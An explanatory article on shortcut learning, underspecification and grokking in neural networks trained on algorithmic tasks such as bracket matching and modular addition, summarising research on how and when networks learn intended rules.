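# Intended Rules and Shortcuts in Neural Networks Trained on Algorithmic Tasks

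## What is a right answer reached by the wrong mechanism?

An algorithmic task is a problem whose correct answer follows from the input by a known, exact rule. Examples include adding two numbers modulo 113, checking whether a string of brackets closes properly, and finding the largest number in a list. Researchers train small neural networks on such tasks because they can compare the rule a network has learned with the rule they wanted it to learn. The two can differ even when every answer so far has been correct. A network that uses a different rule will usually keep giving right answers on inputs that resemble earlier ones, but may fail on other inputs.

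The same problem arises for large language models. No training set covers every situation a model will meet, so the research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* asks which policies training tends to produce by default when several would do about equally well on the training data. That question is hard to pose precisely for a language model, but it has a definite answer for a network that only checks brackets.

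### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Small networks for algorithmic tasks may have fifty thousand weights, and large language models have billions. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on examples whose correct answers, or labels, the researchers already have. After each batch of examples, gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers were from the labels. This procedure doesn't use the rule behind the labels, so it can produce weights that give a low loss without implementing that rule.

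As a network processes an input, each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Most recent experiments on algorithmic tasks use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which treat an input as a row of tokens (a token may be a word, a digit or a bracket). Attention heads carry information between positions. At each token, a head computes how much to take from each of the tokens available to it and passes on the resulting blend.

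Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, so a weight stays large only if its size helps keep the loss low. A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and sometimes learn different rules.

Researchers normally test a trained network on examples held back from training. If these come from the same process as the training examples, they are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD). They may, for example, be longer than the training inputs or in a different order.

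### A worked example

Suppose a network must output the largest of four distinct numbers, and every training list is in ascending order, such as 2, 5, 8, 11. The intended rule, the one the designers want, is "output the largest number". But "output the last number" gives the same answer on every ascending list, whether it is in the training data or held out. Both rules therefore score 100% on an ID test, however many lists it contains.

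The next step is to shuffle the lists. Four distinct numbers have 24 orderings, and 23 of them are not in ascending order. The "last number" rule still gets 5 of those 23 right, or about 22%, because the largest number happens to be last. A researcher who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the network had partly learned to compare numbers.

The other 18 orderings show which rule the network uses, because the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers on them. Such inputs are called disagreement inputs. All 18 are OOD here, but so are the 5 lucky orderings, and the researcher can't use those to tell the two rules apart.

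Even the disagreement inputs separate only the rules that somebody has thought of. "Output the larger of the last two numbers" also fits every training list, and it scores differently again:

| Rule | Lists that run upwards (1 ordering) | Unsorted, largest number last (5 orderings) | Unsorted, largest number elsewhere (18 orderings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the largest number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
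| Output the last number | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Output the larger of the last two | 100% | 100% | 33% |

A network that scored 33% on the disagreement inputs would match neither of the two original rules. To find out what it was doing, the researcher would have to look at which six orderings it got right.

### Shortcut learning

The current use of the word "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together problems that researchers had studied under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Shortcut learning is training that ends in such a rule. In one example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new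 ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they work only on the training examples, while others also work on new in-distribution data. This last group contains the intended rule, which still works on out-of-distribution data, and the shortcuts, which fail there. Their example uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so a network could tell the two apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the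 researchers broke the link between location and category.

Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the feature that mattered. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish it from cases in which the shortcut improves prediction. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the best possible predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. They found that training runs identical except for the random seed could produce networks with different shortcuts, whereas identically trained networks should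 all fail in the same way if the only problem were shortcuts that improve prediction.

Algorithmic tasks with correct labels don't have the ink problem, because the intended rule answers every training input correctly and no shortcut can be more accurate on that data. If a network still learns a shortcut, the explanation must lie in which rules training finds and how easily it finds them.

The usage of "shortcut" has stayed close to the 2020 definition. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution but fail in the real world. Many papers use "spurious features" or "spurious correlations" to mean much the same thing.

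### Three ways to build the data

To study which rule a network has learned, researchers can build training data in which the intended rule and the shortcut agree on every example or on a chosen fraction of them. They can also limit the length or range of the training inputs.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read strings of up to 40 brackets and answer true or false. Under the nesting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing as opening brackets and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Under the counting rule, equal totals are enough. *Patterning* (2026), which reuses the task, sorts the strings into three categories: properly nested, equal in count but badly nested, and neither. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained their networks only on properly nested strings,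 labeled true, and strings that were neither, labeled false, so the two rules agreed on every training string and fit the labels perfectly. They kept 1,000 equal-but-badly-nested strings for the OOD test, where a network that follows only the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows only the counting rule scores 0%.

When both rules fit all the training data, the trained networks show which rule training tends to produce. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on such data, varying the number of layers and heads, the weight decay and the seeds, and all of them reached at least 99% ID accuracy. Because the data fitted both rules for every network, these variations are the natural place to look for the cause of any difference in OOD behaviour. The design cannot show whether a network would learn a rule despite evidence against it, because the data contained no such evidence, or what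 would happen if the rules disagreed on even a few training strings.

Researchers can design a task so that the intended rule and the shortcut agree on only some of the training examples. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained transformers to predict whether the sum of five integers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even. It gave the right answer on a fraction *r* of the training examples, which the researchers set at 0.5 (chance), 0.7 or 0.9.

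They then tested each network on two separate sets of 2,048 lists, one in which the rules always agreed and one in which they always disagreed. Because there are only two possible answers, a network that relies purely on the shortcut gets every disagreeing list wrong, whereas one that guesses gets about 50% right. One-layer transformers trained at *r* = 0.7 or above showed the shortcut pattern, with average accuracy between 90% and 100% on the agreeing lists and between 1% and 20% on the disagreeing ones. The score that indicates a shortcut depends on how the test is built. In the stars and moons experiment it was chance, because the test broke the link between location and category instead of reversing it.

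Partial agreement lets researchers set the price of the shortcut and watch what training does. It also brings a complication, because a network can follow the shortcut in most cases and memorize the exceptions, and its training accuracy will then look the same as if it had learned the intended rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, avoided this in their main experiments by supplying fresh examples throughout training. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One function of some positions, the core feature, gives the label, and a simpler function of other positions serves as the spurious feature. If *P*<sub>same</sub> is the distribution of inputs on which the two functions agree and *P*<sub>diff</sub> the distribution on which they disagree, the training distribution is

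*P*<sub>λ</sub> = λ*P*<sub>same</sub> + (1 − λ)*P*<sub>diff</sub>.

At λ = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 it would agree with the core feature on every input. Even at λ = 0.99 the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly, though a strong correlation made it much slower. But when λ was high, a simple classifier fitted to the last layer's activations could still recover the spurious feature long after the network had learned the core one. Correct answers on disagreement inputs therefore don't prove that a network has lost the shortcut.

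The same method works on language-model agents. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the mathematics. In one training run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. The researchers then added the tag to mathematics problems from a collection outside the training data. The rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model often searched for no good reason and still answered correctly, so a test that scored only final answers would have missed nearly all of this change.

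Yang and colleagues also tested another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, and varied how often it appeared with search in training. When the two appeared together at least 80% of the time, the cue raised the search rate on mathematics problems by roughly 8 to 22 percentage points. At 70% or below, it raised the rate by about 2 points at most. They ran each condition with a single seed, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

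Limiting the length or range of the training inputs is the oldest of the three ideas and the hardest to interpret. Researchers commonly train on short inputs and test on longer ones, and they call success on the longer inputs length generalization. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers show it on certain algorithmic tasks but apparently not on most. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition with the digits in reverse order struggled with numbers longer than those in training. Models that also trained on longer examples of related tasks could handle longer additions. The architecture was evidently capable of longer additions, but training on short additions alone had not taught the models to do them.

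This kind of restriction can create a shortcut that the task itself does not contain. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a copying task in which a sequence consists of some filler, a trigger token, the token to copy, more filler and the trigger again. The intended rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. If both stretches of filler have the same length ℓ, the sequence has 2ℓ + 3 tokens and the token to copy is always at position ℓ + 2, the middle. A model that copies the middle token then gets 100% training accuracy, but it generally fails when the two stretches differ in length.

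The alternative rule is often harder to state than in that example, and then a failure on longer inputs has at least two possible explanations. The network may have learned a rule that works only up to a certain length, or it may carry out the right procedure but break down at positions that did not occur in training. Success on longer inputs can also be misleading. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites work in which transformers learned to copy strings longer than those in training when no token occurred twice, but failed when tokens repeated. One rule that would produce this result is to find the most recently written token in the original string and write the token after it, which works at any length unless a token has two successors.

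### What a known solution provides

In most applications nobody can write down the intended rule, which Geirhos and colleagues point out is why people use machine learning in the first place. Algorithmic tasks are the exception, and the most immediate benefit is that the labels are exact for every input, including strange ones. A program that finds the largest number in a list, for example, gives the right label for any list. Rewards in reinforcement learning can be less reliable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on "distinguishing levels", environments in which the true goal and a proxy for it call for different behavior. Its method assumes a reliable reward in those levels, but the paper concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in just such cases.

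When the intended rule is known, a researcher can also write it and the shortcut as programs, run both on generated inputs, and keep every input on which their outputs differ. This produces as many such inputs as the task allows.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. If the correct procedure needs some intermediate quantity, they can check whether any activation tracks it. For brackets, the natural candidate is depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule needs only the depth at the end of the string, whereas the nesting rule also depends on whether the depth ever fell below zero. An activation that tracks where the depth fell below zero is therefore a clue that the network follows the nesting rule. It is only a clue, because a rule specifies which answer belongs to each input, and different mechanisms, meaning different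 computations inside the network, can produce the same answers.

Researchers who know the correct solution to a task may still not know every shortcut a network could find. Li and colleagues designed their bracket data around two rules and found a third. Of the 30 one-layer transformers they trained without weight decay, 18 answered the OOD strings by the first symbol alone, giving true if it was an opening bracket and false otherwise. These networks scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. That score looks like guessing, and the consistent rule only became clear from the individual answers. The ID data could not have exposed the rule, because none of the networks used it on ID strings, where the first symbol gives the wrong answer on half of the false ones.

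Careful task design can rule out whole families of shortcuts, though not all of them. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) built a task whose answer is the parity of several random bits, that is, whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Dong proves that any predictor that ignores even one of the relevant bits can do no better than chance, so a network that scores well on fresh inputs must be using all of them. The proof holds for that task and others like it. In most tasks, including finding the largest number in a list, a rule that uses only part of the relevant input can still beat chance.

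### Memorizing, shortcuts and wrong goals

A network that has memorized its examples works like a lookup table. In the list task, it might answer 11 for the list 2, 5, 8, 11 because that exact list was in the training data, but give no useful answer for 3, 5, 8, 12. An ordinary ID test detects this failure. Memorization can be temporary. In grokking, a network fits its training data early and becomes accurate on held-out data only much later.

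A network with the "last number" shortcut passes the test that the memorizing network fails, because it has learned a general rule that applies to lists it has never seen. Only disagreement inputs reveal the shortcut. Training on more lists in rising order may fix memorization, but those lists can never separate "last" from "largest", because both rules give the same answer on them.

Calling a failure goal misgeneralization adds a claim about what went wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that keeps its competence in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example, repeated in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin and learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. The reward was correct,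 as are the labels in the list task, so the designers did not specify the wrong objective in either case.

It may be less apt to say that the list network has the goal of outputting the last number, because the network may lack the competence that the agent in the game has. The agent can still run, jump and avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong place, and it would need those abilities to reach the coin. A network that copies the last number may never have learned to compare numbers. If so, it has no ability to find the largest number that it could keep on unsorted lists and use for the wrong goal, and its failure on those lists looks more like missing competence than a misdirected goal.

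## Does grokking show a network switching to the intended rule?

Some networks grok, meaning that they generalize only long after fitting their training data. Google's explainer *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* describes these networks as having "suddenly flipped" from memorizing to generalizing. If that is literally true, researchers who study grokking can watch the intended rule replace memorization.

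### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found the effect in networks that had to complete a table. For every pair of numbers *a* and *b*, the table gives the result of an operation, such as the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 follows 4. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random part of the table and tested it on the remaining entries.

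In their most striking run, they trained a network without weight decay on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly rose before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

The delay depended on how much of the table the network saw. On a task with permutations of five objects, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table from it lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training procedure, more than halving the data needed compared with most of them. On some operations, the networks never generalized. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorized, even with 95% of the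 table in the training set.

### Addition on a circle

Accuracy curves don't show what a network computes after the jump. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They found that the network adds numbers by rotating points on a circle.

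The network represents each number *a* as a point on the circle at angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Each step from one number to the next turns the point by the same angle *w*, so 113 steps make exactly *k* full turns. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), in its embedding, the table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers.

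Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The later layers do this by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Since 113 steps lead back to the starting point, a sum of 120 lands on the same point as 7, and no separate step is needed to find the remainder. The network still has to turn this point into an answer, so it computes a score for each candidate *c*:

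cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct remainder. The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on the input, so the output weights can hold them as constants.

A smaller case, addition modulo 7 with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, shows the arithmetic. With *k* = 1, each step is about 51.4°. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 5 has coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, and the second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. The point (0.623, 0.782) is the position of the number 1, which is the remainder of 8 after division by 7. The scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three distinct frequencies, are:

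| Frequency | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding the scores from all three frequencies widens the gap to 3.5, because different wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at each frequency.

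Modulo 113, a single frequency separates the candidates far less well. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right one.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from ablation, removing or flattening part of a network to see how its answers change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Neither result would make sense if the circles played no part in producing the answers. However, the account doesn't cover every network that learns this task, because some reach the same answers by a different algorithm.

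Multiplication seemed at first to need a different explanation. Researchers looked for a few strong frequencies in networks trained on it, but found every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how they had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which covers every number except 0. We can therefore multiply 3 by 5 by adding their exponents, 1 and 5, and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. When the numbers are ordered this way, the same few-frequency structure appears, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding exponents on a circle. A mechanism can therefore look disorderly only because researchers described it in unsuitable terms.

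### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back through its training and look for them. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy seems to stand still. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls as the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the circle computation, starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies. It stays low as long as memorization can supply the answers without them. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

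| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on held-out pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the second phase, the network relied more and more on the circle computation for its training answers. This change was not visible in the answers themselves, since the network still answered every training pair correctly and failed on the held-out ones. Held-out accuracy jumped in the third phase, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution had to fade first because, on held-out pairs, it added noise that swamped the new circuit's output.

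So the network changed mechanisms gradually. It contained both for thousands of passes, and accuracy rose sharply when one began to outweigh the other.

Both progress measures require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures to monitor this run as it happened. The researchers also say they cannot predict when the transition will come.

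### Why training favours the general circuit

If a network already fits its training data, it isn't obvious why training should change anything. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an answer based on the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is correct, the network can lower the prediction loss further by giving the correct answers higher scores. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which the second term penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting weight from the less efficient to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

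On this account, grokking occurs only if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one and develops more slowly during training. Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation in which they could set both properties. Test loss never fell when they made the general circuit the less efficient of the two, and it fell without delay when both circuits strengthened equally fast.

The amount of training data determines which circuit needs smaller weights. A lookup table needs another entry for almost every new example, but a circuit that adds on a circle already gives the right answer for new pairs. Memorizing therefore needs smaller weights than the circle circuit when there are very few examples and larger weights when there are many, so there must be a critical dataset size at which the two need the same. To check the premise, the researchers trained some networks on random labels,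 which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that the circle computation produced nearly all of the output. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the others didn't.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked is trained further on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, and the network should lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks on the full addition table until they were always right, then continued training on subsets of various sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. The drop was sharp, and it came at the same size whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this too, because weight decay penalizes both circuits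 alike.

In ungrokking, training dismantled the network's circuit for addition even though every example in the smaller dataset still fitted that intended rule. This happened because a short lookup table was more efficient. Near the critical dataset size, the outcome can also be mixed. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended up with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%, long after they had fitted the training data.

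The main difficulty for this account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself have a mild preference for efficient circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, instead emphasize the overall size of the weights. When plotted against that size, training loss typically forms an L and test loss a U, so within a range of sizes a network fits its training data but generalizes badly. A network that starts in this range memorizes quickly and generalizes only once its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard the finding as compatible with their explanation, though they expect that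 in algorithmic tasks something other than large starting weights makes the general circuit slow to learn.

They also note that their explanation relies on there being no circuits between a general one that needs small weights and a memorizing one that needs large weights. A shortcut is an intermediate circuit. It covers many examples with one rule, so it can need much smaller weights than a lookup table, and the argument gives no reason to think the intended rule needs smaller weights than the shortcut. If both fit all the training data and the shortcut needs smaller weights, then by the same reasoning weight decay should favour the shortcut.

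### When the network already passes the test

The modular addition experiments couldn't reveal a shortcut of this kind. Their held-out pairs are a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, so they are in-distribution, and a memorizing network fails on them. The table is also small enough to test completely, and a network that gets all 12,769 pairs right follows the intended rule on every valid input, whatever its mechanism. When training produces such a network, it has replaced memorization with the intended rule, rather than replacing a rule that already passed the held-out test.

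Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied tasks that come closer to that. In one, a transformer had to turn English statements into questions. Two rules fitted the training data. The first moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "the dog doesn't sleep", both produce "doesn't the dog sleep?" But for "the dog that does bark doesn't sleep", the first rule begins the question with "does" and the second, correctly, with "doesn't". The OOD test contained sentences like this one, on which only the second rule works. Another task, choosing the right form of a verb, had the same design.

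On both tasks, OOD accuracy kept rising long after ID accuracy levelled off. Averaged over ten seeds, OOD accuracy rose from under 40% to almost 90% for questions and from under 50% to almost 80% for verbs. Networks also improved late at predicting closing brackets in strings with unfamiliar nesting patterns. Earlier studies, which concluded that ordinary transformers fail such tests completely, had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off.

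Before the change, Murty and colleagues' networks already did well on held-out sentences of the familiar kind, which a lookup table could not do. They must have had some general way of answering that worked on familiar sentences but often failed on unfamiliar ones. "Memorization" therefore doesn't describe the early stage well, even though Murty and colleagues call the change a shift from memorization to generalization. The change is better evidence of a late move from a shortcut to the intended rule than anything in modular addition, although the researchers did not identify the earlier rule inside the networks.

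The move was also far from universal. Of networks with two to ten layers, those of medium depth generalized most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The choice of training sentences also matters. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would separate successful depths from unsuccessful ones. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention grew during training at every depth, so neither could separate them. A score for how closely a network's computation followed a tree of nested phrases was highest at the most successful depth. Even in networks that failed, the trees closest to the computation resembled correct grammar, so a tree-like structure inside a network did not guarantee that it would use the hierarchical rule on new sentences.

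### Combining two facts

A network can also grok in the full sense, with a general circuit that researchers can trace, and still fail OOD. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each, of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The network had to combine two facts to answer a query such as "Barack's wife was born in", without writing down the intermediate entity, Michelle, which the paper calls the bridge entity. The training data contained all the individual facts but only some of the two-step queries. None of those queries used any of the 5% of facts set aside for the OOD test, so those facts appeared in training only on their own.

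After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new ID queries had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on OOD queries did not improve, even after two million steps.

To find out why, the researchers used two techniques. The logit lens applies the network's output weights to a middle layer, to see which word the network would produce if it stopped there. Causal tracing replaces a single activation with its value from a run on a different input and checks whether the answer changes. With these techniques, the researchers found a two-stage circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. Since the layers don't share weights, the upper layers need their own copy of every fact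 that can come second. They stored only the facts that had come second in some training query, so they lacked the OOD facts. The first stage worked even on OOD queries, since the researchers found the correct bridge entity in the middle of the network.

A second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, supports this explanation. It also requires two facts, but the lower layers can look up both at the same time, so the network needs only one copy of each. The network grokked this task too, and this time it succeeded on OOD facts. Wang and colleagues also found that making layers share weights improved OOD performance on the first task.

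The two-step network's procedure is correct, but it fails on some queries because a fact is missing from the part of the network that has to use it. "Shortcut" seems the wrong word for that. ID accuracy did not reveal the gap, but a researcher who had traced the circuit could have worked out which queries would fail.

These experiments also complicate the idea of a critical dataset size. The main run had 7.2 two-step training examples for each single fact they could draw on. A memorizing network would have to store about 314,000 items, and the two-stage circuit at most 80,000. When Wang and colleagues increased the ratio of two-step examples to single facts, the network generalized sooner. When they kept the ratio fixed and enlarged the whole dataset, the relative delay hardly changed, so they argue that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. The two are hard to separate in an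 addition table, because a larger training set is always a larger share of the same table. Their explanation still depends on efficiency, since it compares how much each circuit has to store.

He, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026) that the same late rise in accuracy can occur without the two-stage circuit. They used transformers whose layers share weights, so the networks can learn to answer OOD two-step queries. In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. The bridge entity became readable in its middle layers over the next 200,000 steps, and accuracy on the OOD queries stabilized after a million. They then added training queries in which each relevant OOD fact appeared as the second step after a familiar first step. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, and the network still reached high accuracy on queries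 it had never seen, but they could no longer find the bridge entity at an intermediate stage of the computation using the logit lens. They call these networks "fake grokked".

The researchers trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts, along with some of the old ones. The fake grokked networks memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. A network with the genuine circuit could combine them immediately when the new fact came first. When the new fact came second, it found the correct bridge entity but still failed, so even the genuine circuit did not give it a general ability to combine any two facts.

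Grokking wasn't necessary for the circuit either. When He and colleagues added queries that used the OOD facts in both positions, networks formed the circuit within 300,000 steps and later handled new facts just as well as those that had grokked. The logit lens reads activations only in the vocabulary of the output, so it could miss a bridge entity that the fake grokked networks represent in another form. But those networks' failure on new facts is independent evidence that something was missing. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding data, and only with shared weights, so how often fake grokking occurs is unknown.

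### Which tables have a rule to find

All these explanations assume that the examples determine a general solution. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (October 2026), Gu, Zhao and colleagues asked which tables meet that condition. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. The table for addition modulo *n* is a Latin square, but most follow no compact rule.

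Gu and colleagues study the minimum-norm solutions, an idealized end point of long training with weight decay. These are the weight settings with the smallest sum of squares among those that score the correct label at least 1 higher than every other label on each training entry. There are usually many, and they can disagree about entries that the network hasn't seen. A task is "all-good" if every minimum-norm solution reaches a chosen held-out accuracy, "no-good" if none does, and "mixed" if only some do.

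They prove two results about tables that grow without limit while the network trains on a fixed fraction of the entries. The first concerns finite abelian groups, which include modular addition and any set of such additions carried out side by side. For these groups, the accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution tends to 100%. They first build a small network that adds on circles, as in the work of Nanda and colleagues. Its norm is an upper limit on the norm of every minimum-norm solution. They then show that, for almost every random choice of training entries, no network with a norm this small can fit all of them and still be wrong on a fixed share of the table.

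The second result is that if the table is a Latin square drawn at random, any possible learner's chance of reaching any fixed positive accuracy on the unseen entries tends to zero. The proof only needs to count Latin squares. A vast number of them fit the same training entries, and a learner can make only one guess for all of them. Longer training cannot help, because the training entries don't determine the correct answers for the unseen entries.

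The theorems concern very large tables, so the researchers also ran experiments on tables with 97 symbols, training on 30% of the entries. (For a table of this size, the formula in the second theorem excludes only accuracies above about 84%.) They took the addition table and shuffled its rows, columns and symbols. The result looks like noise to a person, and the polynomial that describes it has over 9,000 terms, but the task is unchanged for a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols. Ten shuffled tables with three seeds each gave 30 runs, and the median held-out accuracy was 1.000. As controls, they built eight Latin squares from random matchings, whose polynomials are just as complicated. All 24 control runs fitted the training entries but ended with a held-out accuracy below 0.0014, whereas guessing would give about 0.01. A network can do worse than guessing because each symbol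 appears only once in any row or column of a Latin square, so predicting a symbol already seen in the same row or column is always wrong.

The experiments show that a network can generalize on a table with a complicated formula if the table has a simple underlying structure. They don't directly confirm the theorems, because nobody checked whether the trained networks were minimum-norm solutions. It is also not known whether a typical random square has any good minimum-norm solution, or whether any family of tables stays mixed as it grows.

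Gu and colleagues found an outcome between memorization and learning the full rule. They built tables using 64 symbols in which a simple rule determined which of two groups the answer belonged to, but the exact symbol within that group was random. On held-out entries, networks identified the correct group over 98% of the time, but their median accuracy on the exact symbol was no better than chance. A researcher who counted only exact answers would have concluded that the networks had memorized everything.

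### Repeating the experiment

It is hard to judge from single runs how reliably a network groks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often a transformer with only 11,856 weights grokked addition modulo 10, counting a run as grokked if held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Weight decay therefore made grokking more common up to a point, but the strongest setting prevented it.

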